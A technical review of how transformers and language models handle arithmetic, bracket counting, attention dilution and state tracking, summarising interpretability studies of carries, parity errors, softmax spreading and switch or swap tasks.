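|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 86% | 82% |
| 5% | 81% | 46% | 36% |
| 10% | 66% | 21% | 12% |

A model can therefore get 99% of close carries right and still fail on nearly one in five 100-digit sums. Under this formula, any error rate above zero brings accuracy close to zero once the numbers are long enough.

To test the formula on each model, the researchers selected sums with exactly 15 close carries that the model had either answered correctly or got wrong through a close carry error. They chose p to match the model's overall error rate on these sums, then looked at where the first error occurred. If errors are independent, the chance that the first error comes after exactly i correct close carries is p(1 − p)ⁱ.

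Gemma 3 27B followed this prediction closely. Several other models were less likely to fail at the last close carry, which fits their greater accuracy on the lowest digits. The researchers set p from the overall error rate, so the test checks only where the errors fall, not whether p stays the same as numbers get longer. Wen and colleagues report that longer numbers increase the noise, possibly because of attention dilution. More noise would make accuracy fall faster than the formula predicts with a fixed p.

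### Newer models and written reasoning

The Google study still appears to be the most recent test of leading models on addition at each length, though all the commercial models in it have since been superseded. Its prompt asked for just the answer, so its results are little evidence of how well the models could add if they wrote out each column from right to left. They would then have written down every carry before they needed it.

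*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, August 2026) tested newer models on a mix of 44 number tasks, which included fractions, comparisons and counting digits as well as addition. On inputs longer than the usual range, GPT-5.4 gave exactly the right answer 40.2% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 50.0%. Gemini 3 scored 63.4% with minimal reasoning and 85.0% with high reasoning, which used 21 times as many tokens. On shorter inputs, more reasoning lowered Gemini 3's score from 92.5% to 86.4%. These scores combine all the tasks, so they don't show how accurate the models are at addition.

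Dalton's November 2026 study of Olmo-3-7B covers only addition, with numbers of two, four and six digits. It compared the model at three successive stages of training. Written reasoning significantly improved the accuracy of only the final version, by 6.2 percentage points on sums where the model finished its answer both with and without reasoning. The two earlier versions were more accurate when given the final version's reasoning than with their own. The final version had apparently learned to write more useful reasoning, which the earlier versions could already use. But on six-digit sums, the final version often kept reasoning without reaching an answer.

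## Multiplication and errors that keep the last digit plausible

Long multiplication ends in a long addition, but the columns are harder to fill. Two four-digit numbers have 16 partial products, one for every pair of digits. This is how they combine in 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965:

| Column | Partial products | Sum | Carry in | Running total | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1×5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
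| Tens | 3×5 + 1×1 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 3×5 + 3×1 + 1×0 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| Thousands | 8×5 + 3×1 + 3×0 + 1×5 | 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
| Ten thousands | 8×1 + 3×0 + 3×5 | 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| Hundred thousands | 8×0 + 3×5 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| Millions | 8×5 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| Ten millions | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The last digit of the running total goes into the answer, and the rest carries to the next column.

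The units digit of the answer depends only on the last digits of the two inputs. The leading digits depend mostly on the inputs' leading digits, since 8.3 × 5.0 = 41.5 puts the answer near 41 million. The middle digits have no such shortcut. The ten-thousands digit, for example, depends on three partial products from its own column and, through the carry, on ten more from the columns to its right.

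The carries are also larger than in addition, where adding two numbers never carries more than 1. Multiplying 9999 by 9999 carries 35 out of the thousands column. A small mistake can change several digits. If the tens column above carried 2 instead of 1, the next three totals would be 20, 50 and 28, and the answer would be 41,780,065, which is only 100 too high but has three wrong digits.

### Wrong digits that stay odd or even

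In *Close enough?* (October 2026), Bolton, Tilaye and Day looked for patterns in such mistakes. They gave five small models 16,991 multiplications, from one digit by one digit up to three digits by four. The prompts were bare, and the models could write at most ten tokens, which left almost no room for working.

Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of the products right, and its wrong answers were off by an average of only 1.1%. In the tens column, 92.7% of its 3,542 wrong digits had the same parity as the right digit (both odd or both even). An example would be answering 1,672 for 47 × 36, which is 1,692. Random wrong digits would match the right digit's parity 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits share it.

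The result is less striking in the units column, where 89.8% of wrong digits kept their parity against a chance level of 79.1%. Chance is that high because the model writes mostly even digits in that column, which makes sense since a product is odd only if both inputs are odd.

The pattern changes at the other end of the answer, where 64% of wrong digits in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by one, which always changes the parity. Bolton and colleagues attribute these errors to carries. But a rough estimate of the answer's size would also produce them, and the study did not look inside the models to find out which was the cause.

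The parity effect varied greatly between models:

| Model | Wrong tens digits that kept their parity | Products right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |

Reading one digit per token does not explain the difference. Gemma reads numbers this way and shows no effect, and Llama showed none when the researchers put spaces between the digits to separate them. Bolton and colleagues suggest that Llama and Gemma may be too inaccurate to show the effect. But Qwen3.5-2B was right only 26.5% of the time on products of two three-digit numbers, and 91% of its wrong hundreds digits still had the correct parity.

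A single misread digit may explain the milder effect in Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Suppose a model misreads one digit in one of a column's partial products and does everything else correctly. If the other digit in that product is even, the product stays even. With random digits, about 66% of the resulting wrong digits would have the correct parity. That is close to the figures for these two models but well below Qwen3.5-2B's 92.7%, so Qwen3.5-2B probably tracks parity separately in some way.

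The noisy quantisation model of addition did not fit these errors. On all 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers, its best fit to Qwen3.5-2B's error rate had an R² of −1.74, which is worse than assuming the same error rate everywhere. One likely reason is that a language model can get the partial products wrong before it reaches any carry. But these products have at most four digits, so the test does not cover the two columns where off-by-one errors dominate, and a version of the noise model might still work there.

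### Familiar sub-steps in GPT-3 and GPT-4

Researchers had noticed the shortcuts at both ends of a product some years earlier. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, found that GPT-4 got only 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and that models often got part of an answer right when the whole was wrong. To predict which parts, they used relative information gain:

(H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y)

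Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about an output digit Y, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty left once some input digits X are known. The result is 1 if those inputs determine the digit and 0 if they give no information about it. The last digits of the inputs determine the last digit of the product, and their first digits give a lot of information about its first digit. The models' partial successes followed these patterns.

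Dziri and colleagues proposed that models get answers entirely right by matching familiar sub-steps. They trained a GPT-3 model further on multiplication, broke each calculation into a graph of intermediate results, and checked how often the same pieces had appeared in the training data. The pieces appeared much more often for products the model got right. This is only a correlation, and pieces that are common in training may also be easier. Other evidence came from products of four-digit and two-digit numbers, a size the model had not seen in training. Of its correct answers, 82.3% followed written working with at least one mistake, so the model can't have got those answers just by following its working.

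GPT-3 was trained on about 1.8 million products and was nearly perfect on others of the same sizes, but it failed on larger ones. Dziri and colleagues suggested that transformers may have inherent limits on such tasks, but acknowledged that their budget kept them from testing more data and longer training.

Later models could multiply longer numbers before failing. In the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng said that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit multiplication, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 struggled beyond nine digits. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, still found that accuracy declined steeply in several model families, often to near zero for problems harder than multiplying two five-digit numbers without zeros. The models read the numbers correctly over 99% of the time, even from images and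 audio, so the failures came from the calculation.

*LLM Mental Math*, an informal check by sanand0 updated in June 2026, gave models seven multiplication problems, five times each. The largest multiplied two nine-digit numbers. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right. This shows that the limits seen in GPT-4 did not apply to language models in general. It does not show what the models can do in a single pass, because they could write out their working.

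### The running total that ordinary training misses

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compares a network that fails at multiplication with one that succeeds. Both were transformers with two layers and four attention heads per layer, trained from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. The units digit came first, so the digits were written in the same order as the carries.

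The first network, trained only on questions and answers, got about 81% of digits right but only about 1% of whole products. It quickly learned the units, the tens and the leading digit, and later the hundreds, but never learned the four digits between the hundreds and the leading digit. A network with 12 layers did no better.

*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced the method used to train the second network. At first, each training example includes the written working, which for 12 × 34 would be 48 + 360. The training program then removes a few tokens of working at a time, starting from the beginning, until only the question and answer remain. After this training, Bai and colleagues' network got all 1,000 test products right without writing any working.

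Inside this network, Bai and colleagues found a two-stage process:

1. **Storing pairs.** At each position, an attention head in the first layer attends mainly to one digit from each number. It stores a weighted average of their two vectors, which identifies the pair but is not yet their product.
2. **Collecting them.** When the network writes an answer digit, heads in the second layer read from the few positions that hold the pairs it needs.

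To compute the hundreds digit of 8331 × 5015, the network needs the digit pairs in 3×5, 3×1 and 1×0, plus the pairs from the tens and units that determine the carry. The researchers traced the attention patterns that combine these pairs. They also trained probes to read the running total of each column, which is 49 for the thousands here. The probes were much more accurate in this network than in the one that failed.

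They then tested whether the network had failed because it lacked the running total. They again trained without any written working, but attached a linear readout to each of two attention heads in the second layer. An extra term in the loss penalised the squared difference between each readout and the true running total. With this term, a two-layer network reached 99% accuracy. The original architecture could therefore hold a nearly exact solution, but ordinary training had not produced it.

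The second network's perfect score does not prove that it multiplies exactly, because 1,000 random tests can miss rare failures.

The structure of the successful network may also explain the parity errors. Its final layer arranges the digits as a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. A disturbance that moves a digit around its pentagon changes 4 to 0 or 8, for example, but keeps it even. If Qwen3.5-2B represents digits in a similar way, it could get a digit wrong but keep its parity, but nobody has tested this.

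### Can one failed training method show a limit?

UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* described the failing network as stuck "no matter how long it trains". An obvious objection is that a failure under one training recipe says little about what networks can learn. Several studies support it, all with transformers that write no working:

- Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, padded all numbers with zeros to the same length and reversed the product.
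- Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, reversed the product and added layers.
- Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, put a space token between digits.

| Study | Size of product | Before the change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 5 × 5 digits | 1% | 100% |
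| Qiu and colleagues | 5 × 5 digits | 0% | 99.9% |
| Satariyan and colleagues | 4 × 4 digits | 1% | 89% |

With Shen and colleagues' method, a 12-layer network also handled much longer numbers. It was almost perfect up to 12 digits by 12 and got 84% of 15-digit products right. Even ordinary training does not always fail. Deng and colleagues report that, without any working in training, GPT-2 Small got 29% of four-digit products right and a model with 2 billion weights got 95%.

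The objection therefore holds against any general claim that transformers can't learn multiplication, or can't learn it without written steps. It does not undermine Bai and colleagues' narrower finding about what their failing network lacked. The cause of that failure is less clear, because their 12-layer network also had the two changes that worked for Qiu and colleagues, extra layers and a reversed product. The amount of training data may matter, since Shen and colleagues used 300,000 examples and Satariyan and colleagues used a million.

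Studies differ much less in which digits are hard than in overall success rate. In Qiu and colleagues' one-layer network, the units digit was always right, while several middle digits were right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. Satariyan and colleagues' networks learned the outermost digits first and the middle two last. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) saw learning spread inwards from both ends even when one of the numbers had a single digit. They attribute this to training, which picks up the simplest correlations between inputs and outputs first.

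Better training can also change what kind of approximation remains. In Satariyan and colleagues' best network, the vector at the space before each digit encodes the incoming carry as an angle on a ring. The researchers replaced this vector for the thousands digit with one from another product that had a different carry but, in most cases, the same column sum. When they did this just before the last layer, the digit changed to match the new carry in 84% of cases. This test can't show whether the vector holds the carry alone or the column's running total. In either case, the network computes something much closer to long multiplication than to a set of shortcuts for the two ends of the product. Its remaining errors were almost always off by one and mostly in the middle two columns, as expected if the angle is slightly wrong.

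Rounding can remove such small errors before they accumulate. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) trained a network with 321 weights to apply one local rule repeatedly to a grid of binary digits, rounding every cell to a whole number after each step. The network trained on numbers of up to 6 bits and made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits. A transformer given the same grid learned the single step perfectly but failed when it had to repeat the step on larger grids. However, the grid already contains every partial product, so Wei's network only had to learn to line them up, add them and carry.

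## Counting brackets by averaging

Long multiplication needs a running total for every column. Attention doesn't naturally produce totals, because its output is an average. A network can learn to use an average in place of a count, but this works only for text within a certain range of lengths.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a clear case of this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes circuits easier to trace.

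One of the researchers' test tasks was to close a list. A flat list, such as [a, b, c], ends with one closing bracket. A nested list, such as [ [a, b], [c, d] ], ends with two, which the model can write as a single token. The researchers searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task with every other node frozen at its average activity. After some tidying by hand, seven nodes and four connections remained.

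### Detector, average and threshold

The circuit works in three steps:

1. **Detection.** The token for an opening bracket writes to three entries of the residual stream. An attention head in layer 2 combines them into one value, which is high at opening brackets.
2. **Averaging.** This head's queries are almost zero and its keys are constant, so every position gets nearly the same score. Softmax turns n equal scores into n weights of 1/n. The head therefore outputs the plain average of the detector over all the text so far.
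3. **Thresholding.** A head in layer 4 uses this average as its query. The head has an attention sink, a fixed score that competes with the tokens for attention but adds nothing to the output. If the average is low, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head stays almost silent. If the average is high, the tokens win and the head signals two closing brackets.

The sink makes the last step close to a yes-or-no decision. With a single token competing against it, the token's weight is

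1 / (1 + exp(sink score − token score))

This is 0.7% when the token scores 5 below the sink and 99.3% when it scores 5 above.

### A count divided by the length

Suppose the detector outputs exactly 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for any other token. With k opening brackets among n tokens, the average output is k/n. This average determines k if n is fixed, but if n varies, the same average can correspond to different counts.

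Suppose also that the network writes two closing brackets whenever the average is above 0.1:

| Tokens so far | Average with one opening bracket | Average with two |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 (wrong) | 0.40 (right) |
| 10 | 0.10 (right) | 0.20 (right) |
| 15 | 0.07 (right) | 0.13 (right) |
| 40 | 0.03 (right) | 0.05 (wrong) |

The algorithm classifies a text with one bracket correctly if the text has at least 10 tokens, and a text with two brackets correctly if it has at most 19. It is therefore an exact algorithm for telling one bracket from two in texts of 10 to 19 tokens. Changing the threshold shifts this range, but the longest length can't be more than about twice the shortest, because two brackets in a text of 2n tokens have the same average as one bracket in n.

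A network could avoid the problem by also measuring the length. A second head that averages a marker found only on the first token outputs 1/n. The quantity k/n − 1.5/n is negative for one bracket and positive for two, at any length. For 40 tokens, it is −0.0125 or +0.0125. But this margin also shrinks as the text grows, so at some length rounding errors would start to matter.

### Two predicted failures

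Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that a long nested list would make the model fail by diluting the average until it dropped below the threshold. This is a harder test than explaining failures already seen. They tried lists of up to about 70 elements on the full model, with no nodes removed. As the lists grew, the depth signal fell from roughly 0.27 to 0.1, and the model went from closing the lists correctly to preferring a single bracket. Most of their models read up to 256 tokens at a time, so the model had probably seen lengths like these in training.

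The other prediction was that an unrelated opening bracket earlier in the text would raise the average. The researchers placed a comment above a flat list. The comment warned against distraction and ended in a stray opening bracket, and the model then closed the list with two brackets. In the simplified version above, a flat list of 12 tokens has an average of 0.08. Adding a six-token comment with one stray bracket raises it to 2/18, or 0.11, which is over the threshold.

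The circuit as described has no signal for closing brackets either. A bracket that has already been closed should therefore affect its count too, although the reported example uses an unclosed one.

The tests on the full model matter because pruning can create a misleading circuit. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a 2026 replication on English sentences, found a head that attended strongly to a person's name in the full model but spread its attention uniformly after pruning. The pruned version still worked because its remaining values were large only at names. Pruning also produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate on a nonsense task. Uniform attention in a pruned circuit is therefore weak evidence that the original model averages. A full model that fails on long lists as the signal shrinks is much better evidence.

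Gao and colleagues also found that long lists cause errors in ordinary dense models of similar ability, so the weakness doesn't come from forcing weights to zero. The dense models may well use a similar average, but the shared failure doesn't prove it. The dense models are also small, because they were matched in ability to the sparse ones. The team estimates that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, which kept both kinds far below the level of commercial systems.

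### Why softmax attention spreads out

The bracket-counting head spreads its attention evenly from the start. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that heads that focus on a few tokens must also eventually spread their attention out as the input grows.

Suppose all attention scores lie between m and M, and call the difference δ. Softmax may also divide the scores by a temperature θ, where a lower temperature gives sharper attention. The largest possible numerator for any token is exp(M/θ). The denominator has n terms, each at least exp(m/θ). So no token can have a weight above

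exp(δ/θ) / n

For a fixed δ and θ, this goes to zero as n grows. The scores can't grow with the length of the text to offset this, at least in a transformer built from continuous parts with a finite vocabulary. Such a transformer starts from finitely many token vectors, averaging keeps values within their existing range, and a continuous feed-forward layer keeps a bounded range bounded.

The text length at which the limit starts to matter depends on the head. Veličković and colleagues ran Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured δ in every head. The average was 5.69, and exp(5.69) is about 296. At θ = 1, a head with that spread can give any one token at most 7.4% of its attention at 4,000 tokens, or 0.3% at 100,000. The head with the widest spread had a δ of 14.78, so the bound has no effect on it until the text passes 2.6 million tokens. The theorem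 therefore guarantees that sharp attention fails at some length, but that length may be far beyond anything the model will read.

The researchers also trained a network with a single attention head to find the item with the highest priority in a set, using sets of up to 16 items. Its accuracy fell steadily on larger sets:

| Items | Ordinary softmax | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
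| 128 | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

The last column shows the results with the remedy that Veličković and colleagues propose, which lowers the temperature when attention is too spread out. It needs no retraining here, but the gain is never more than four percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero would put all the attention on the highest-scoring item, but in large sets this was often the wrong item. They call their remedy ad hoc and say it is more important to develop networks that don't rely entirely on softmax.

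### Remedies for retrieval and for counting

Several later proposals make the sharpening depend on length, because the lead in score that a token needs grows with log n. *TabICLv2* (2026) describes a method called Scalable Softmax, which multiplies every score by s·log n, where the network learns s. If one token outscores n others by a gap g, its weight is then

1 / (1 + n^(1 − s·g))

This approaches 1 as n grows, provided s·g is greater than 1.

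Another approach gives most tokens a weight of exactly zero. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), a replacement for softmax called α-entmax keeps a weight of 1/k on each of k relevant tokens however long the input is, if their scores are far enough above the rest. *DashAttention* (2026) proves that applying softmax to only the k highest scores also prevents attention from spreading without limit. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes retrieval failures at the million-token scale to this spreading, and tries both length-dependent scaling and discarding documents before the softmax.

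These methods help a head find a few relevant tokens, but they wouldn't fix the bracket counter. Its scores are all equal, and multiplying them by the same number leaves them equal. If the head attended only to opening brackets, it would average a list of ones and get 1, however many there were. Counting requires attention that adds without dividing by the total. Veličković and colleagues list this among their alternatives, but warn that it makes ranking items much harder.

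Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, uses counting for the same highest-priority task. For each item, the network counts how many other items outrank it, and the answer is the item with a count of zero. The network compares counts exactly and passes on only the yes-or-no results. In all ten training runs, after training on sets of at most 16 items, it was right on at least 99.95% of sets at every size up to 16,384. The best previously published method scored 62.7% at 4,096 items.

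Mohsenvand's experiments also show errors other than dilution. A version of the network trained with a soft count fell to 42% at 4,096 items. Reading the same weights at zero temperature brought it back to at least 99.96%, so the network had learned the right comparisons and dilution had caused the errors. Ordinary softmax networks also computed scores that were off by a few thousandths of the priority range. If priorities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the top two differ by about 0.06 on average among 16 items, but by only 0.0002 among 4,096. With a gap that small, the wrong item can get the highest score, and sharpening can't fix that. A third kind of error builds up in networks that apply the same layer repeatedly and carry inexact numbers from one round to the next.

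This exactness takes a lot of memory and computation. Mohsenvand's general layer stores a state for every pair of items, and doubling the number of items multiplies the work in each round by eight.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

A network can also count by combining several rough signals into a finer one. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to determine how many characters are already on the current line, how wide the lines are and whether the next word will fit. In one prompt, the line has 42 of a maximum 50 characters and the next word needs ten, so the model should start a new line. Undercounting by two characters would make the word seem to fit.

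The tokens don't come with character counts, so the model has to estimate them. Several attention heads in the first layer each attend to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then spread their attention over the tokens that follow. Each head roughly estimates the number of tokens in the line this way and multiplies it by an average length of about four characters. It then corrects the result if the tokens are longer or shorter than usual.

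Each head covers only part of the line, but the heads switch at different distances, and the model adds their outputs. Together, five heads in the first layer predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. Probes after the second layer were still typically off by about five characters, which Gurnee and colleagues attribute partly to noise in the model's count.

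The model uses the same strategy to estimate how much room is left on the line. Other heads compare the current count with the width of the previous line, and each responds most strongly at a different distance from the edge. One of them gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, so that head alone can't distinguish the two cases. Adding the outputs of three such heads resolves the ambiguity, much as combining several frequencies does in modular addition.

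Both models count with imprecise attention, but Haiku restarts its count at every line break, while the bracket counter averages over everything it has read. Haiku also uses many overlapping estimates, whereas the bracket circuit relies on one number and one threshold. Haiku predicted line breaks with high probability by the third line at every width tested, from 15 to 150 characters. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* found that a small transformer trained on a similar task became accurate at the same time as its internal representation of the character count formed.

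However, some of Haiku's counting heads attend to the symbols "@@", which mark positions in listings of code changes, as well as to the line break they use as a reference point. Gurnee and colleagues found that inserting these symbols into ordinary prose, without changing the line's length, split the heads' attention between the symbols and the real line break and disrupted the model's prediction of a new line. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried in the same place, most had only a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly symbols used in code or as separators.

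## Keeping track of a changing state

The bracket counter could work with an average because the order of the brackets did not matter. In many other tasks, the answer depends on the order. One example is a switch that stores 0 or 1 and is controlled by a list of instructions. "Write" sets the switch to a given value, "ignore" comes with a value that has no effect, and "read" must be answered with the stored value. After "write 1, ignore 0, write 0, ignore 1, read", the right answer is 0.

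It is harder to track a row of objects as pairs of them swap places. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives BCA, but the same swaps in the opposite order give CAB.

The obvious exact method is to keep the current state s and update it with each new instruction x:

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

A recurrent network can update a state any number of times, because it applies the same weights at each step. A transformer can make only a limited number of these updates in a single pass. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that each update needs the result of the previous one, so every new state has to appear in a later layer than the last. A 12-layer model that worked this way would run out of layers after about 12 updates. It could continue by writing out each state as text and reading it back, but most of the research below is about answers given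 in a single pass.

### Combining steps in pairs

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) showed that a transformer doesn't have to go through the states one at a time. Each instruction is a rule that turns any state into another, so a network can combine two neighbouring rules before computing the state they apply to.

Suppose the row ABC goes through four swaps: places 1 and 2, places 2 and 3, then the same two swaps again. One layer can merge each pair of swaps into the rule "move the first object to the end". The next layer merges the two copies of that rule into "move the last object to the front", which gives CAB. Each layer doubles the number of steps covered, so 100 steps take 7 layers and 1,000 steps take 10.

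This shortcut is exact because grouping the steps differently doesn't change the result as long as their order stays the same. However, L layers can cover at most 2^L steps. The shortcut also needs vectors about as long as the number of possible states. That is manageable for five objects, which have 120 arrangements, but not for a board game.

Some tasks need even fewer layers. For the switch, one attention head can look up the most recent "write". For parity, attention can count the 1s in a string and a feed-forward layer can convert the count to "odd" or "even". Liu and colleagues prove that a fixed number of layers is enough for every task that breaks down into switches and counters that wrap around, although the layers may have to get wider as the input grows. This covers swaps of three or four objects. A fixed number of layers isn't enough for swaps of five unless TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes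 of logic circuits that computer scientists believe to be different, are the same.

The researchers then trained small transformers on 19 such tasks, with sequences of 100 steps. On every task, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind, even with five objects. But the learned shortcuts failed on unfamiliar inputs. For parity, accuracy fell when the share of ones differed from the 50% used in training, probably because the feed-forward layer has to learn separately whether each count is odd or even. Only about one in 62,000 random 100-bit strings has more than 70 ones, so training gives almost no practice with such counts.

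Accuracy also fell sharply on longer sequences. An LSTM, a recurrent network that predates the transformer, had perfect accuracy in both tests. Liu and colleagues also trained a transformer to write out each state and to favour recent tokens, and it matched the LSTM's perfect accuracy in both tests.

### Rare errors in a one-bit memory

The switch looks like the easiest case, since a transformer needs only two layers to handle it exactly. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023), the same researchers tested whether training finds such a solution. They used sequences of 256 instructions, with 80% "ignore" and 10% each "write" and "read". The transformers appeared to learn the task perfectly. The researchers then tried sequences with 98% "ignore" instructions, where the last "write" is often far back, and sequences with only 10%, where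 "writes" are frequent.

Rare, irregular errors appeared on both kinds of sequence. Their rate varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and even between copies of the network saved during one run. A wrong bit can't be a near miss, because a bit has only two possible values. The errors also didn't share a weak spot that an engineer could add a check for.

Attention dilution may explain some failures on the sparse sequences. For "reads" late in a sequence, the last "write" is more than 50 instructions back about 0.5% of the time in training, but about 60% of the time when 98% of instructions are "ignore". On dense sequences, the last "write" is usually one or two instructions back, so distance can't explain the errors. The model may instead fail to favor the latest "write" over several others close by. Liu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified one-layer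 model, even attention that picks a single token can pick the wrong "write" unless the weights meet a precise condition.

The team trained 10,625 transformers to look for a way to fix the errors. Penalties that pushed attention to focus on fewer tokens cut the errors about tenfold, but some heads then focused sharply on an outdated "write". Larger networks and more data of the same kind helped much less than adding sparse and dense sequences to the training data. With that mixture, 6 of 25 runs showed no errors in testing.

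A one-layer LSTM made no errors in any of 100 runs after training on a twentieth of the data. This doesn't prove the LSTM was exact, since even 300,000 correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of about 1 in 100,000.

### Two mechanisms for tracking swaps

The early studies showed which shortcuts a transformer could represent, but gave little evidence about which ones it learned. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) examined the internal workings of models trained to track up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. Most of their experiments used Pythia-160M, a small 12-layer language model, which had to give the new order after every rearrangement.

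Using activation patching, the researchers changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the original activity at one layer over longer and longer stretches until the original answer came back. If a network merges steps in pairs, information about early steps should move towards the end in jumps that double in length with each layer. The stretch that has to be restored should grow in the same way, and it did. Using probes, the researchers also found that each layer had computed the order for sequences about twice as long as the previous layer had.

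Some models seemed to rely on pairing alone, which Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm, while others also used a parity shortcut. Each order of the objects can be reached by either an odd or an even number of swaps, but never both, so knowing the parity rules out half of the possible orders. That leaves 3 of 6 for three objects and 60 of 120 for five. In these models, attention heads in the early layers focused on the rearrangements equivalent to an odd number of swaps, and the later layers used something like pairing to choose among the remaining orders. With three objects, the model arranged the six orders as a triangular prism, with odd orders on one triangle and even orders on the other. The multiplication network described earlier had a similar prism for odd and even digits.

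Both mechanisms were almost perfect up to roughly the length used in training, and then accuracy dropped steeply. They left different failure signatures:

| Mechanism | As sequences get longer |
|---|---|
| Pairing alone | The order and its parity start to go wrong at the same length |
| Parity, then pairing | The order goes wrong first, while its parity stays right for longer |

A model that tracks only the parity can still guess the order of three objects correctly a third of the time, instead of a sixth. Models that used pairing alone generally handled longer sequences, so the parity heuristic gave no lasting advantage. The step that completes the answer after parity seems brittle and may rely partly on memorised cases.

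The two types of model diverged early in training. Those that used pairing alone got better at parity and order together, while the others first learned parity for all 100 steps and only then began to learn the order. Several things influenced the outcome:

- **Starting point.** Pythia models that had already trained on ordinary text tended to learn pairing alone, and those trained from scratch tended to learn the parity shortcut. GPT-2 models split about evenly in both cases.
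- **Order of the examples.** Shuffling the same training data could switch a model from one mechanism to the other.
- **An earlier task.** Training on parity first led models to the parity shortcut, even pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have used pairing alone. Training first on artificial documents, in which some rearrangements tended to occur together, always led to pairing alone. Random sequences had no such effect.

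Li and colleagues found no sign that any model updated the state one step at a time. They also note that their tests check for features any pairing algorithm must have, and that other procedures might share those features. The models' accuracy dropped steeply beyond the training length, so whatever they learned was at best exact on shorter sequences.

### Longer sequences and newer networks

Step-by-step updating carries over from short sequences to long ones because the rule is the same at every step. Transformers don't seem to benefit much from this. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) found that transformers learn to track a state fairly efficiently at one fixed length but need far more data to learn several lengths, even when all of those lengths appear in training.

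*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) reports the broadest recent test. The researchers trained networks with 275 million weights on 8 to 256 changes to a set of variables and tested them on up to 64,000 changes. They compared transformers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design for language models, and separately tested four commercial models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

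| Kind of change | Transformers trained on the task | Gated DeltaNet trained on the task | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a variable once | fail on longer sequences | perfect | strong |
| Overwrite it with a new value | fail on longer sequences | perfect | strong |
| Add a number to it | fail on longer sequences | perfect | fall to chance on long inputs |
| Swap two variables | don't fully learn even the training lengths | perfect at the training lengths only | fall to chance on long inputs |

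Overwriting a variable is the switch task with more values, so the commercial models' strong results suggest that the weakness seen in 2023 matters less at their scale. On the two harder kinds of change, their accuracy fell to chance level between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The best transformers trained on the task started to get worse at about ten times the training length. So did the best version of Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent model, on swaps, which shows that recurrence alone doesn't guarantee an exact algorithm.

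The study also gave pretrained models the same problems in different wording. Small models were almost perfect at the easiest task in one format but close to chance when the task involved named spreadsheet cells. An exact procedure for updating variables would not depend on their names, but the models may have misread the problem rather than failed to track the state.

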